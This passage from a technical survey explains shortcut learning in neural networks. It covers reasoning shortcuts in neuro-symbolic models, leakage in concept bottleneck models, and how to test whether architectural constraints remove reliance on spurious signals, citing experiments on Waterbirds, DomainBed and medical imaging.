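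The table gives the accuracy of direct answers from an eight-layer network on problems with a depth of up to 6. Guessing gives 50%.

| Changes | Random problems, as in training | Problems built in levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 56.8% |
| Counterfactual problems only | 55.7% | 58.2% |
| Mask and corrective objective | 98.4% | 81.0% |
| All three | 98.4% | 85.7% |

Without any of the changes, the network did well on familiar problems but little better than guessing on unfamiliar ones, as expected if it had learned a shortcut. With only the counterfactual problems added, it lost most of its accuracy on familiar problems and barely improved on unfamiliar ones, apparently because deduction was still too hard to learn from the final answers.

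The corrective objective had the largest effect. Averaged over all combinations of the changes, it added 18.9 points on the problems built in levels, while the mask added 8.4. The proof by Xu and colleagues assumes correct intermediate results, which written proofs provide in a different form. *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) likewise includes step-by-step supervision and algorithmic alignment among the three principles of teaching networks to execute algorithms.

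### What depth and shared layers added

With all three changes, deeper networks did much better. The table gives accuracy on the problems built in levels. All of these networks trained only on problems up to depth 6.

| Layers | Direct answer, depth up to 6 | Direct answer, depth 7 to 12 | Written proof, depth 7 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7% | 62.7% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 96.6% | 60.3% | 83.5% |
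| 32 | 99.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 81.8% | 98.3% |
| 128 | 100.0% | 93.2% | 98.3% |

With 32 layers, accuracy was nearly perfect within the trained range. Beyond that range, the accuracy of direct answers improved unevenly and stayed below that of written proofs. Doubling the maximum number of statements to 60 made the deeper problems even harder. At 128 layers, accuracy on these problems was 78.0% for direct answers and 83.0% for written proofs.

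Extra depth helped only when the corrective objective encouraged the network to use it for deduction. Without that objective, networks with 16 and 32 layers did no better than one with eight. Extra width helped less than extra depth. An eight-layer network with 16 attention heads per layer instead of four reached 90.6% within the trained range.

Vompa and Tammet also compared eight separate layers with one layer applied eight times. When the layers included the usual fully connected part, the looped network was more accurate on the problems built in levels (95.9% against 89.1%). Without that part, the two were about equal, at 85.9% and 85.2%. A shared layer therefore seems to need enough capacity to carry out a whole step of the algorithm.

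The loop did not help with proofs of depth 7 to 12, where both versions with the fully connected part got 63.4% right. A network that completes one round of forward chaining per repetition cannot finish a proof of depth 12 in eight repetitions, which may explain part of this result. On another test set, with more circular rules and up to 60 statements, the looped network was 6 points worse at these depths.

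### When training finds a different algorithm

Forward chaining needs about one layer for each round, so a depth of 6 should take about six layers. In the experiments, direct answers did not consistently match written proofs on the problems built in levels until the network had 48 layers. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that they cannot fully explain why training required more layers than the algorithm needs.

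One possible reason is that the network learned a mixture of methods. The researchers estimated how confident an eight-layer network was in the right answer at each layer. When every rule had three premises, this confidence settled after about as many layers as the proof had rounds, as expected from forward chaining. When every rule had one premise, it settled after about log₂ of the number of rounds. This fits a method that combines rules, turning "A implies B" and "B implies C" into "A implies C", much as the parallel solution for automata combines functions. That method works on simple problems but fails on harder ones, because the number of combined rules can grow exponentially when each rule has several premises.

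On random problems of depth 6, the looped network also settled before completing six repetitions. Vompa and Tammet read this as a sign that sharing weights does not prevent shortcuts. But a network that combines rules correctly could also settle early, so this does not prove that the network used a spurious feature. On the problems built in levels, the same network took at least as many repetitions as the proof had rounds.

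Alignment can also fail because designers chose the wrong algorithm to align with. Xu and colleagues tested graph networks on subset sum, which asks whether some of the given numbers add up to zero. The graph networks did poorly because no known form of dynamic programming solves the problem efficiently in general. They then built a network that lists every subset, applies the same learned module to each and takes the maximum of the results. This network got 98% right because the module only had to check whether a single subset adds up to zero. However, 20 numbers have more than a million subsets, so the network has the algorithm's long running time as well as its accuracy.

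## Fixing the program that combines learned concepts

In the subset-sum network, the designers supplied almost the whole algorithm, so the network had to learn only a single small check. Neuro-symbolic predictors apply the same idea to raw input such as photographs. A learned extractor identifies named concepts in the input, such as "red light" or "the digit 3", and a fixed program or logical rule computes the label from them. Training data usually contain only the labels, because annotating every concept by hand is expensive. Designers hope that a correct program will force the extractor to learn correct concepts, since wrong concepts should produce wrong labels.

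DeepProbLog, one of the best-known systems of this kind, computes the probability of a label y for a picture x as

p(y | x) = Σ_c u(y | c) p(c | x)

Here p(c | x) is the probability the extractor gives to a combination of concepts c. If every combination has exactly one label, u(y | c) is 1 when the rule derives y from c and 0 otherwise. Suppose a car has to stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and the extractor gives the red light a probability of 0.9 and the pedestrian 0.2. The extractor treats the two as independent, so the probability of stopping is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. When the right answer is to stop, training raises this probability, which it can do by raising the probability of a red light even if the picture shows only a pedestrian.

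### A car that stops for the wrong reason

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes an example in which a car learns to classify pedestrians as red lights. The car still stops whenever it should, so the training labels don't reveal the mistake. Engineers then reuse the extractor in an ambulance, whose program allows it to ignore red lights in an emergency. As a result, the ambulance drives on towards the pedestrians.

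They call this a reasoning shortcut and define it as a concept distribution that reaches the highest possible likelihood on the training labels but differs from the true concepts. Since the likelihood is already at its maximum, neither longer training nor more examples of the same kind will remove the shortcut.

The cow classifier relied on a correlation between animal and ground, but the car can confuse red lights with pedestrians without any such correlation. The rule treats the two alike, so the labels don't distinguish them even if they appear in every combination. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case in which the only supervision is that the digits in two pictures must add up to the digit in a third. An extractor that reads every picture as 0 always satisfies this constraint.

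In their overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) point out that a model with reasoning shortcuts can still be accurate and obey its rules. The harm comes when someone reuses the model's concepts under another rule or relies on them as an explanation. For example, the car would stop for a pedestrian but report a red light as the reason.

### Counting the label-perfect assignments

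Whether a correct program is enough can be settled by counting. Let g be the true concepts in a picture, β(g) the label that the rule derives from them, and α(g) the concepts that the extractor reports. The intended assignment is α(g) = g. Marconato and colleagues prove that the number of assignments that get every label right is

Σ_(α in A) 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in supp(G)}

where A is the set of assignments that the extractor can express, supp(G) is the set of concept combinations that occur in the data, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. In words, go through every way of renaming the true concepts and count those that never change a label. The intended assignment is always among them, so any count above 1 means that shortcuts exist.

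Suppose two pictures each show a 0 or a 1, and the label is their XOR, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. An extractor that sees both pictures together can turn any of the four combinations into any other. The combinations 00 and 11 share the label 0, so each can become either 00 or 11 without changing the label, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. The combinations 01 and 10 also give 4, so 4 × 4 = 16 assignments get every label right.

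When the extractor processes each picture separately, reading every picture as 0 (or as 1) fails because the digits would always match. Only two assignments get every label right. One reads both digits correctly, and the other swaps every 0 and 1.

If the label is the sum of the digits, only 00 has the label 0 and only 11 has the label 2. The pairs 01 and 10 share the label 1, so the joint extractor can still swap them or read both as the same pair. This gives it 4 assignments that predict every label correctly. The separate extractor has only one. It must read each picture of a 0 as 0 because two 0s sum to 0, and it must then read a 1 as 1 because a 0 and a 1 sum to 1.

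| Extractor | XOR | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Sees both pictures together | 16 | 4 |
| Processes each picture separately | 2 | 1 |

The structure of the extractor removes most of the shortcuts, and whether any remain depends on the program. If M combinations of concepts share a label and the data contain all combinations, a joint extractor can map those M combinations to one another in M^M ways without changing the label. For example, if a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, three of the four combinations mean "stop", so 3³ = 27 assignments predict every label correctly.

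The theorem assumes that each picture determines its concepts, that each combination of concepts has one label, and that style, such as handwriting, varies independently of the concepts. The last assumption excludes ordinary spurious signals. If every 3 in the training data were in blue ink, an extractor could recognise 3s by the ink and still count as correct, so even a count of 1 does not rule out that kind of shortcut.

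A model can also mix assignments. Under XOR, a model could give equal weight to the correct reading and the flipped one. For the pair 01, it would then report 01 or 10 with 50% probability each, and the label would still be right every time. DeepProbLog cannot express this mixture because it treats the digits as independent. Two independent digits at 50% each also produce 00 and 11, so the label would be right only half the time. To fit the labels, such a model has to choose one reading with full confidence, so users cannot tell from its confidence that the reading may be wrong. The overview by Marconato and colleagues reports that, for the common probabilistic methods, ruling out all the unmixed shortcuts also rules out the mixtures.

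### Separate processing in practice

Designers can change four things in the counting formula: the rule, the range of the data, the assignments the extractor's architecture allows, and the training objective, which determines what an assignment has to achieve. Marconato and colleagues tested remedies for each, using DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks. The Semantic Loss predicts labels with a separate neural layer and penalises the network when its concepts and labels break the rule. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth.

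The first experiments used XOR of three bits and addition of two handwritten digits, with every combination present in the training data. The researchers trained each method until they had 30 models that fitted the labels almost perfectly. All of these models had learned a reasoning shortcut on XOR, as had 83% to 100% on addition. When the researchers changed the architecture so that each concept depended only on its own input, no model had a shortcut on either task.

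For addition, this agrees with the theorem, since two pictures of the same digit d must add up to 2d, which determines how d is read. The result for XOR depends on the number of bits. If one network reads all three bits, flipping every bit reverses the label, so only the intended assignment fits the labels. With two bits, or any even number, the flipped reading would still get every label right.

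Using the same network for each digit is a form of weight sharing, and it is easy to do when each digit comes in its own picture. In the car example, traffic lights and people appear in the same photograph. If the car's red-light concept could depend only on traffic lights and its pedestrian concept only on people, only one of the 27 label-perfect assignments would remain. But to process the two kinds of object separately, the designers would first need something that can tell a traffic light from a person.

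### When the data leave out combinations

Separate processing is also not enough when the training data are incomplete. In a task called MNIST-EvenOdd, the network learns addition from 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. The network can then learn to read even digits as odd ones and vice versa. For instance, it can read 4 as 9 and 8 as 3, because both pairs add up to 12 and training includes no mixed pair, such as 4 and 3, that would reveal the error.

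The table shows how well the extractors recognised the digits. The scores are F1-scores, which combine missed and false detections into a number from 0 to 100. All the models processed the digits separately.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Some concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
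| Entropy and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without a remedy, the models recognised almost no digits correctly, yet their scores on the sums were 85.1, 99.3 and 98.1.

Reconstruction requires a second network to redraw the picture from the concepts and a description of its style. It penalises an extractor that maps two different digits to the same concept, because the second network then lacks the information to draw the right one. For two-bit XOR with a joint extractor, this would cut the 16 label-perfect assignments to 4. Reconstruction has no effect on an exchange in which each digit still maps to a different concept, and the exchange of even and odd digits can take this form. The entropy remedy, which pushes the model to use all the concepts about equally often, has no effect on such an exchange either.

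Labels for some of the concepts can prevent such an exchange, but labels alone helped only the Semantic Loss, and only a little. Combined with the entropy remedy, they worked well for the other two methods. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the Semantic Loss benefits less because its extra neural layer gives it more freedom. This fits the counting argument, since a learned layer between concepts and label can compensate for wrong concepts.

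### Several tasks and concept labels

A second task that applies a different rule to the same concepts narrows the choice further, because an assignment must then get the labels of both tasks right. For example, if the first task is the XOR of two bits and the second is their product, the two labels together give the same information as the sum of the bits. Adding the second task therefore reduces the number of label-perfect assignments from 16 to 4 for the joint extractor and from 2 to 1 for the separate one.

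Marconato and colleagues tried this with three pairs of digits. Models that learned only addition scored 0 on the digits themselves, and those that learned only multiplication scored between 38 and 78. Learning both together raised the score to at least 98 for all three methods. No other single remedy did as well on data with missing combinations. However, it requires a second task that uses the same concepts, and many applications may not have one.

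The gains were smaller on real driving scenes. The BDD-OIA dataset has four possible actions and 21 concepts, such as obstacles and traffic lights. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. The entropy remedy raised these scores to 72.1 and 48.1. Concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. Some of the remaining errors came from the labels. In many scenes, the annotators had marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent, so the models learned to do the same.

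### Symmetries of the constraints

Before training anything, designers can check whether their rules leave room for shortcuts. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat this as a puzzle in which each output of the network is an unknown and the rules are equations. Suppose four outputs a, b, c and d stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, each used once, and the rules are

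a + d = 3, b + c = 3

The intended solution is (0, 1, 2, 3), but seven others also work, including (0, 2, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 2, 0). Because the two equations have no output in common, swapping the digits within one pair doesn't affect the other, and the two pairs can also be exchanged.

A natural test is to swap two digits in a valid solution and see whether the rules still hold. Takemura and colleagues prove that if the intended solution is the only one, every such swap must break a rule. But every swap can also break a rule when there are other solutions. For example, suppose there are three outputs and each must be one more than the last, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two digits breaks a rule, but (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) are all valid because the rules don't fix the first output. Fixing any one output leaves only one solution. The four-output puzzle needs two fixed outputs,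 since fixing b determines c but a and d can still be swapped.

In general, checking for shortcuts is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. But on eight benchmark tasks, a standard solver took less than a second to enumerate up to 10,000 alternatives. When it found shortcuts, a repair procedure fixed outputs to their intended concepts, one at a time. This removed every shortcut on six of the tasks, but some remained on the other two after 100 rounds. The table shows five of the six repaired tasks. The one-to-one column counts only shortcuts in which no two outputs share a concept.

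| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | One-to-one shortcuts | Outputs fixed in repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two digits | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kandinsky (patterns of shapes) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |

The single shortcut for XOR is the flipped reading from the worked example. Reconstruction cannot detect exchanges like the one-to-one shortcut for MNIST-EvenOdd, which helps explain why it failed there.

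The repair takes little work on the digit tasks. On the last two tasks, the procedure had to fix every output, which amounts to supplying the whole answer by hand. Both counts come from a few artificial examples for each rule, so a full training set might leave fewer shortcuts. But the result supports the driving experiment, where a handful of traffic rules does very little to determine what 21 concepts mean.

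### Tying each output to one logical statement

How a system translates its rules into a training signal may also affect which concepts it learns. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, write the rules as a matrix in which every entry refers to one definite statement, such as "the first picture is a 2 and the second is a 3". When a rule is broken, the correction goes directly to the outputs responsible. They argue that this one-to-one link reduces shortcuts, because a network can't satisfy a rule by making several statements partly true.

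They tested the method on MNIST-Half, where the digits 0 to 4 appear in only four sums:

0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 4 = 6

Two incorrect readings also fit. One maps 2, 3 and 4 to 3, 2 and 3, and the other maps them to 4, 1 and 2. The matrix method got 41.1% of the digits right, as did NeurASP, an older system that also spells out each statement. Logic Tensor Networks got 19.1% and DeepProbLog got 0.2%.

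These figures are weaker evidence for the method than they seem. All three readings get 0 and 1 right, but the two shortcuts get all the other digits wrong. Because 0 and 1 make up about 41% of the test pictures, a model with a reasoning shortcut would score 41.1%. The systems that scored lower found none of the three readings because they failed to fit the rules, which is an optimisation problem.

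Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 leaves the correct reading as the only solution. NeurASP then reached 97.4% and the matrix method 68.3%. Two more sums raised the matrix method to 99.5%. DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2% throughout, even though no shortcut remained, so having a unique solution does not guarantee that training will find it.

Another experiment removed all labels for the digit 6 and instead supplied the rule that a picture is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule without learning anything about 6s by never calling an upside-down picture a 9. The Semantic Loss did this every time and recognised no 6s. The matrix method recognised 92.3% of them, but DeepStochLog, which works with probabilities, recognised 97.7%. NeurASP recognised none, despite its one-to-one link. Takemura and Inoue conclude that the link alone is not enough and that the optimisation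 method also matters.

### Neural module networks and the layout of the program

In a neural module network, the steps of the program are small learned networks called modules. A layout, often derived from the wording of a question, determines how to connect them. To answer "Is there a cat left of the car?", one layout runs the "cat" and "car" modules in parallel and passes both results to a "left of" module. Another runs the three modules in a chain, each working on the output of the one before.

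In 2018, Bahdanau and colleagues compared such layouts in *Systematic Generalization*, using artificial pictures and questions about pairs of objects. The networks trained on a small subset of the possible pairs and were tested on the rest. Modular networks generalised much better than general-purpose ones when their modules were arranged side by side, but those with modules in a chain did not generalise to the new pairs. When the networks learned their layout during training, it was often one that generalised poorly.

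The side-by-side layout and the chain differ in much the same way as separate and joint extractors. In the side-by-side layout, the module for "car" receives only the picture, so it has to find cars in the same way whatever the other object is. In the chain, it also receives the results of the earlier modules, so it can learn a response that works only for the object pairs in the training data. Dividing a network into modules therefore does little to prevent shortcuts if a module's input carries information about what the other modules are doing.

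### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model also predicts named concepts first and computes the label from them alone, but it learns the second step too. This removes a constraint that the fixed program imposed. In the addition example, the separate extractor could not swap 0 and 1 because the sums would be wrong. A learned second step can compute 2 minus the sum of the swapped digits, so the swapped reading again gives the correct label every time.

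Concept bottleneck models usually avoid this by training on concept labels, which many neuro-symbolic systems are designed to work without. Newer versions get the concepts from pretrained language and vision models instead of human annotators. Marra and colleagues warn that these newer versions may inherit the pretrained models' errors about a concept along with their knowledge.

Even correctly labelled concepts can carry a spurious signal, a problem researchers call leakage. The extractor usually passes on a probability, which can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose a model sorts birds by the concept "webbed feet", and the extractor gives webbed feet a probability of 0.99 against water and 0.90 against land. Both values mean "yes", so the concept looks accurate, but the second step can recover the background by checking whether the value is above 0.95.

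In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage, in which learned concept values carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. The obvious fixes did not fully remove it.

Rounding each value to 0 or 1 removes the leak in the bird example, since 0.99 and 0.90 both become 1. A smaller leak remains because the extractor's mistakes can still depend on the background. If the extractor misses webbed feet mainly on land, the rounded value still gives some information about the background. Rounding also tends to lower accuracy, because it removes leaked information that helps the model predict the label when the named concepts do not determine it.

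In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez traced this loss of accuracy to having too few concepts and to an extractor that predicts each concept without regard to the others. They let the extractor use earlier concepts when predicting later ones, and added a side channel for information that the named concepts leave out. With these changes, models with rounded concepts predicted labels almost as accurately as leaky models did, and predicted concepts much more accurately. However, the information in the side channel is unnamed, so a spurious signal that rounding keeps out of the concepts can still reach the label through it.

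## Testing whether a constraint has removed the shortcut

A design that blocks a spurious signal in one place may still let it affect the prediction by another route, so designers have to test the trained network. A higher score is weak evidence that the constraint has removed the shortcut, because the constrained network may also have more weights, better pretraining or more careful tuning.

### Conflicting signals and accuracy by group

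The most direct test uses pictures in which the two signals point to different labels, such as a cow on sand. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) prioritises such tests over accuracy on an ordinary test set. But a network that calls the cow a camel may have failed to recognise the cow, or it may have recognised the cow and given the sand more weight. The paper separates these cases with two more tests on objects overlaid with textures. One weakens the texture and checks whether the network recognises the object, and the other weakens the object and checks whether the network answers from the texture alone. For the cow classifier, the equivalent pictures would be a cow on a plain grey background and an empty pasture.

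A second test measures accuracy separately for each combination of label and spurious signal. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports results for plain training on Waterbirds, where 95% of the training birds appear on a matching background. Accuracy was 90.7% on average but 64.9% on the worst group.

Worst-group accuracy can also rise while the model relies on the shortcut as much as before. Suppose designers add a constraint to the cow classifier and test it on 1,000 pictures. The invented table gives accuracy before and after the change, with the number of pictures in brackets.

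| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 90% → 98% (450) | 50% → 58% (50) |
| Camel | 50% → 58% (50) | 90% → 98% (450) |

Average accuracy rises from 86% to 94%, and worst-group accuracy from 50% to 58%. However, accuracy is still 40 points lower when the animal is on the wrong ground. The new network is more accurate in every group but relies on the ground as much as the old one. Scores for small groups are also imprecise. With 50 pictures, a score of 58% has a standard error of about 7 points, so a good test set has many pictures in every group.

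### Changing only the spurious signal

Different groups contain different animals, some of which may be harder to recognise. A paired test avoids this problem by changing only the spurious signal in a picture. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, cut birds out of their photographs and pasted each onto both a water and a land background, which gave 11,788 pairs. They measured how often a network that had classified a bird correctly gave the same answer on the other background.

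The paired test can lead to a different conclusion from worst-group accuracy. A vision transformer with 86 million weights got 89.3% of the worst group right, compared with 80.5% for a convolutional network with 211 million. But their answers were consistent for almost the same share of pairs, 93.9% and 92.9% respectively. Much of the transformer's advantage may therefore come from recognising birds better.

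A network that always answers "waterbird" is consistent, so consistency alone is not enough either. Some inconsistency can be acceptable, because the optimal classifier may also use the spurious signal. Hermann and colleagues' shortcut-bias measure accounts for this.

### Removing the constraint and nothing else

These tests measure reliance on the shortcut but do not identify what changed it. To find that out, designers need a control, which is the same network without the constraint, trained on the same data and tuned with the same effort. One such control was the copy of the Abstractor that had standard attention in place of the bottleneck.

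Matching the number of weights can be difficult, because many constraints work by removing weights. A 3-by-3 convolution filter has 9 weights, while a fully connected layer that maps a 28-by-28-pixel image to an output of the same size has 614,656. A fully connected control can match the convolution's output size or its number of weights, but not both. Running one control of each kind helps, because if the constrained network relies less on the spurious signal than both controls do, neither output size nor weight count is a likely explanation.

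Unequal tuning can make one design seem better than another that is equally good. If accuracy varies between settings with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 settings will be about 3.7 points above the average, so a new design tried at 20 settings will usually beat an equally good control run once. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) guards against this by giving the rival methods it had to adapt the same search budget as its own method. It also lists which methods receive group labels, and at what stage.

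### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Comparisons between whole architectures rarely meet these conditions. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers on four datasets of small images. They added a 4-by-4-pixel white square to every training image, in a different place for each class, and compared accuracy on test images with and without the square. The gap was largest for the transformers and smallest for the convolutional networks on all four datasets. It grew with longer training and higher learning rates.

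This experiment supports a conclusion only about the networks that Suhail and Sethi trained. They report neither the networks' sizes nor whether any were pretrained, so the ranking may not come from the architecture alone. The square also reveals the class only through its position, a kind of signal that convolution makes harder to use. A background or a tint might produce a different ranking. The learning rate changed the gap, so a fair comparison would also require tuning the learning rate for each architecture.

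Ghosal and colleagues found that pretraining can reverse the ranking. They compared a small transformer of 21.8 million weights with a convolutional network of 23.5 million on Waterbirds. After pretraining on 12.8 million images, the transformer got 85.5% of the worst group right and the convolutional network 75.1%. After pretraining on 1.3 million images, the scores were 46.7% and 63.5%. (The two versions of the transformer also differed in how their designers varied the pretraining images, so the amount of data may not explain the whole reversal.)

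Convolutional networks also differ greatly among themselves. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, fine-tuned four networks pretrained on ImageNet. In one task, each photograph had a handwritten digit blended strongly into its corner, and the digit matched the photograph's class in nearly all the training pictures. In the other, the background matched the bird. The table shows how many percentage points each correlation added to the error on test data that lacked that correlation.

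| Network | Digit in the corner | Bird background |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) | 9.7 | 10.1 |
| DeiT-Ti (transformer) | 14.1 | 17.9 |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 21.0 | 16.1 |
| VGG-11 (convolutional) | 45.2 | 22.8 |

Some of the convolutional networks score higher than the transformer and others score lower, so whether a network uses convolution is a poor predictor of how much it will rely on a shortcut. These networks also differ in size and age, so the table does not isolate the effect of any one part of the architecture.

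### Validation data that contain the answer

Designers choose a network's settings by its accuracy on validation data. If the spurious signal still predicts the label in those data, this favours settings that help the network use the shortcut. If it does not, the choice of settings relies on information about which signal to avoid, even when training does not.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared plain training with eight special methods. Their test suite, DomainBed, contains seven datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and cartoons. They trained networks on all but one of a dataset's domains and tested them on the one left out. All methods used the same network architecture on a given dataset. The researchers tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and repeated the entire study three times, training 45,900 networks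 in total.

The settings were chosen by accuracy on one of three kinds of data: held-out data from the training domains, each training domain left out in turn, or data from the test domain. The table compares plain training with invariant risk minimisation, Arjovsky and colleagues' method. In Colored MNIST, the link between a digit's colour and its label changes between domains.

| Data used to choose settings | Colored MNIST, plain | Colored MNIST, invariant | All seven datasets, plain | All seven datasets, invariant |
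|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| One training domain left out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

On Colored MNIST, the special method gained nearly 12 points over plain training when the researchers chose settings on the test domain, but nothing when they chose them on the training domains. Across all seven datasets, no method beat plain training by more than one point under any of the three rules. Plain training also beat the results earlier papers published for special methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this partly to a larger network and careful tuning, which the earlier comparisons had not held equal.

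DomainBed compared training methods, but structural settings such as the size of a mask or the capacity of a small detector raise the same problem. OccamNets, for instance, needed no group labels in training but were tuned on unbiased validation images. This is common practice. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) acknowledges that every method in its comparison uses group labels to select the final model, including methods designed to work without them.

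One reason to allow it is that practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least a little data from the place where they will use it, as *Moment Alignment* (2025) argues. This is reasonable if the control gets the same data. But designers who have such data can also train on them, for example by refitting the last layer on a balanced set, so a structural constraint should have to beat that option too.

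A few unbiased examples are not enough for either purpose. Delzer and Bender describe a validation set with only two examples from the rare groups. A network that guesses has a 25% chance of getting both right, so if designers try 20 such networks, about five will appear perfect on these groups.

### What later benchmarks found

Spurious signals may still be harmful even though plain training did well in DomainBed. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular benchmarks change the data without changing the spurious correlation in a harmful way. On such a benchmark, a network can rely on the shortcut without losing accuracy, so a constraint that removes the shortcut brings no improvement. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) finds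 a related problem within test sets. Networks with higher ordinary accuracy usually do better on shifted data too, but this pattern fails on some coherent subsets of that data, and averaging over all of them hides the failure.

Benchmarks also disagree about which methods work. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. They propose that a valid benchmark should make plain training fail on some groups, give different methods different scores, and rank methods in much the same way as similar benchmarks do. To judge similarity, they calculate

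K = log [ P(worst group | reweighted network) / P(worst group | plain network) ]

where each P is the probability that a network assigns to the correct labels of the worst group. The reweighted network has the same structure but gives rare groups more weight in training. A high K means that the spurious correlation is a large part of what makes the task difficult for that structure. For example, a network that receives only shades of grey cannot use the colour in Colored MNIST, however strongly it predicts the label. K should then be close to zero if colour is the only spurious signal. A low K is not proof of a successful constraint, though, because it also occurs when both networks fail equally.

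### Where shortcuts form in a network

A test of the output does not reveal which layers are responsible. To find out, Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each of their four networks into six blocks of layers. They trained one copy on clean data, in which the spurious signal did not predict the label, and another on skewed data, in which it usually did. They then trained mixtures of the two:

- **Clean early blocks.** The first few blocks come from the clean network and the rest train on skewed data. If the extra error disappears, the early blocks of the skewed network were encoding the spurious signal.
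- **Skewed early blocks.** The first few blocks come from the skewed network and the rest train on clean data. If extra error remains, the early blocks have lost part of the intended signal.

The mixed networks trained at the same time as the originals, on the same pictures in the same order, so only the skew differed. The researchers conclude that earlier layers mostly encode the spurious signal and later layers mostly lose the intended signal.

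The exact place depends on the network and the signal. With the digit in the corner, keeping the first three blocks clean removed 81% of the transformer's extra error but only 19% of VGG-11's. Keeping VGG-11's fourth block clean as well raised its figure to 91%. When the spurious signal was the link between gender and hair colour in photographs of faces, the fifth block contributed most in all four networks.

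Retraining only the last layer of the skewed network on clean data removed 67% to 88% of the extra error. The earlier layers had therefore kept much of the intended signal, but the last layer was not using it.

No single block accounted for the whole shortcut. In the digit experiment, a single skewed block in an otherwise clean network caused at most 10% of the extra error, because the other blocks adapted to it. Similarly, a soft constraint on one layer may fail because the other layers can adapt and carry the spurious signal in another form. A hard cut that everything has to pass through avoids this problem, but it has to come before the two signals mix, and the results for VGG-11 and the transformer suggest that no position suits every network. This evidence is indirect, because Tsoy and Konstantinov changed each block's training data, not its structure.

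### A benchmark in medical imaging

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, directly tested a constraint on one layer. Their networks reduce each image to four numbers. Two predict the disease and the other two predict the confounder, a property such as the patient's sex that is correlated with the disease in the training data. Disentanglement means keeping these two kinds of information separate, which most of the methods do by penalizing dependence between the pairs.

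In the chest X-ray task, the networks had to detect fluid around the lungs. The patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images, and the inverted test reversed this correlation. In the table, guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100. The third column shows how accurately a simple classifier could read the patient's sex from the disease pair, where 50% would mean that no information about sex remained.

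| Method | Ordinary test | Inverted test | Sex readable from disease pair | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 79 | 46 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalanced data | 88 | 84 | 67% | 2 |
| Distance correlation penalty | 79 | 49 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation penalty and rebalanced data | 88 | 85 | 54% | 3 |
| Mutual information penalty | 88 | 85 | 52% | 52 |

The plainly trained network also had two separate pairs, so dividing the layer alone did not keep the confounder out. Adding a penalty on distance correlation, a measure that is zero only when the pairs are independent, barely helped on the original data. The penalty worked much better after the researchers rebalanced the data by repeating images from the rare combinations.

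On the inverted test, rebalancing alone did about as well as the best combination, although it left more information about sex in the disease pair. A network can encode a signal without using it, so the two measures can disagree. The penalty helped more clearly on retinal scans with an artificial filter as the confounder, where rebalancing alone scored 90 on the inverted test and the combination with distance correlation scored 98. Plain training scored 74 on the inverted test but 99 on the ordinary scans, where every method scored 98 or 99.

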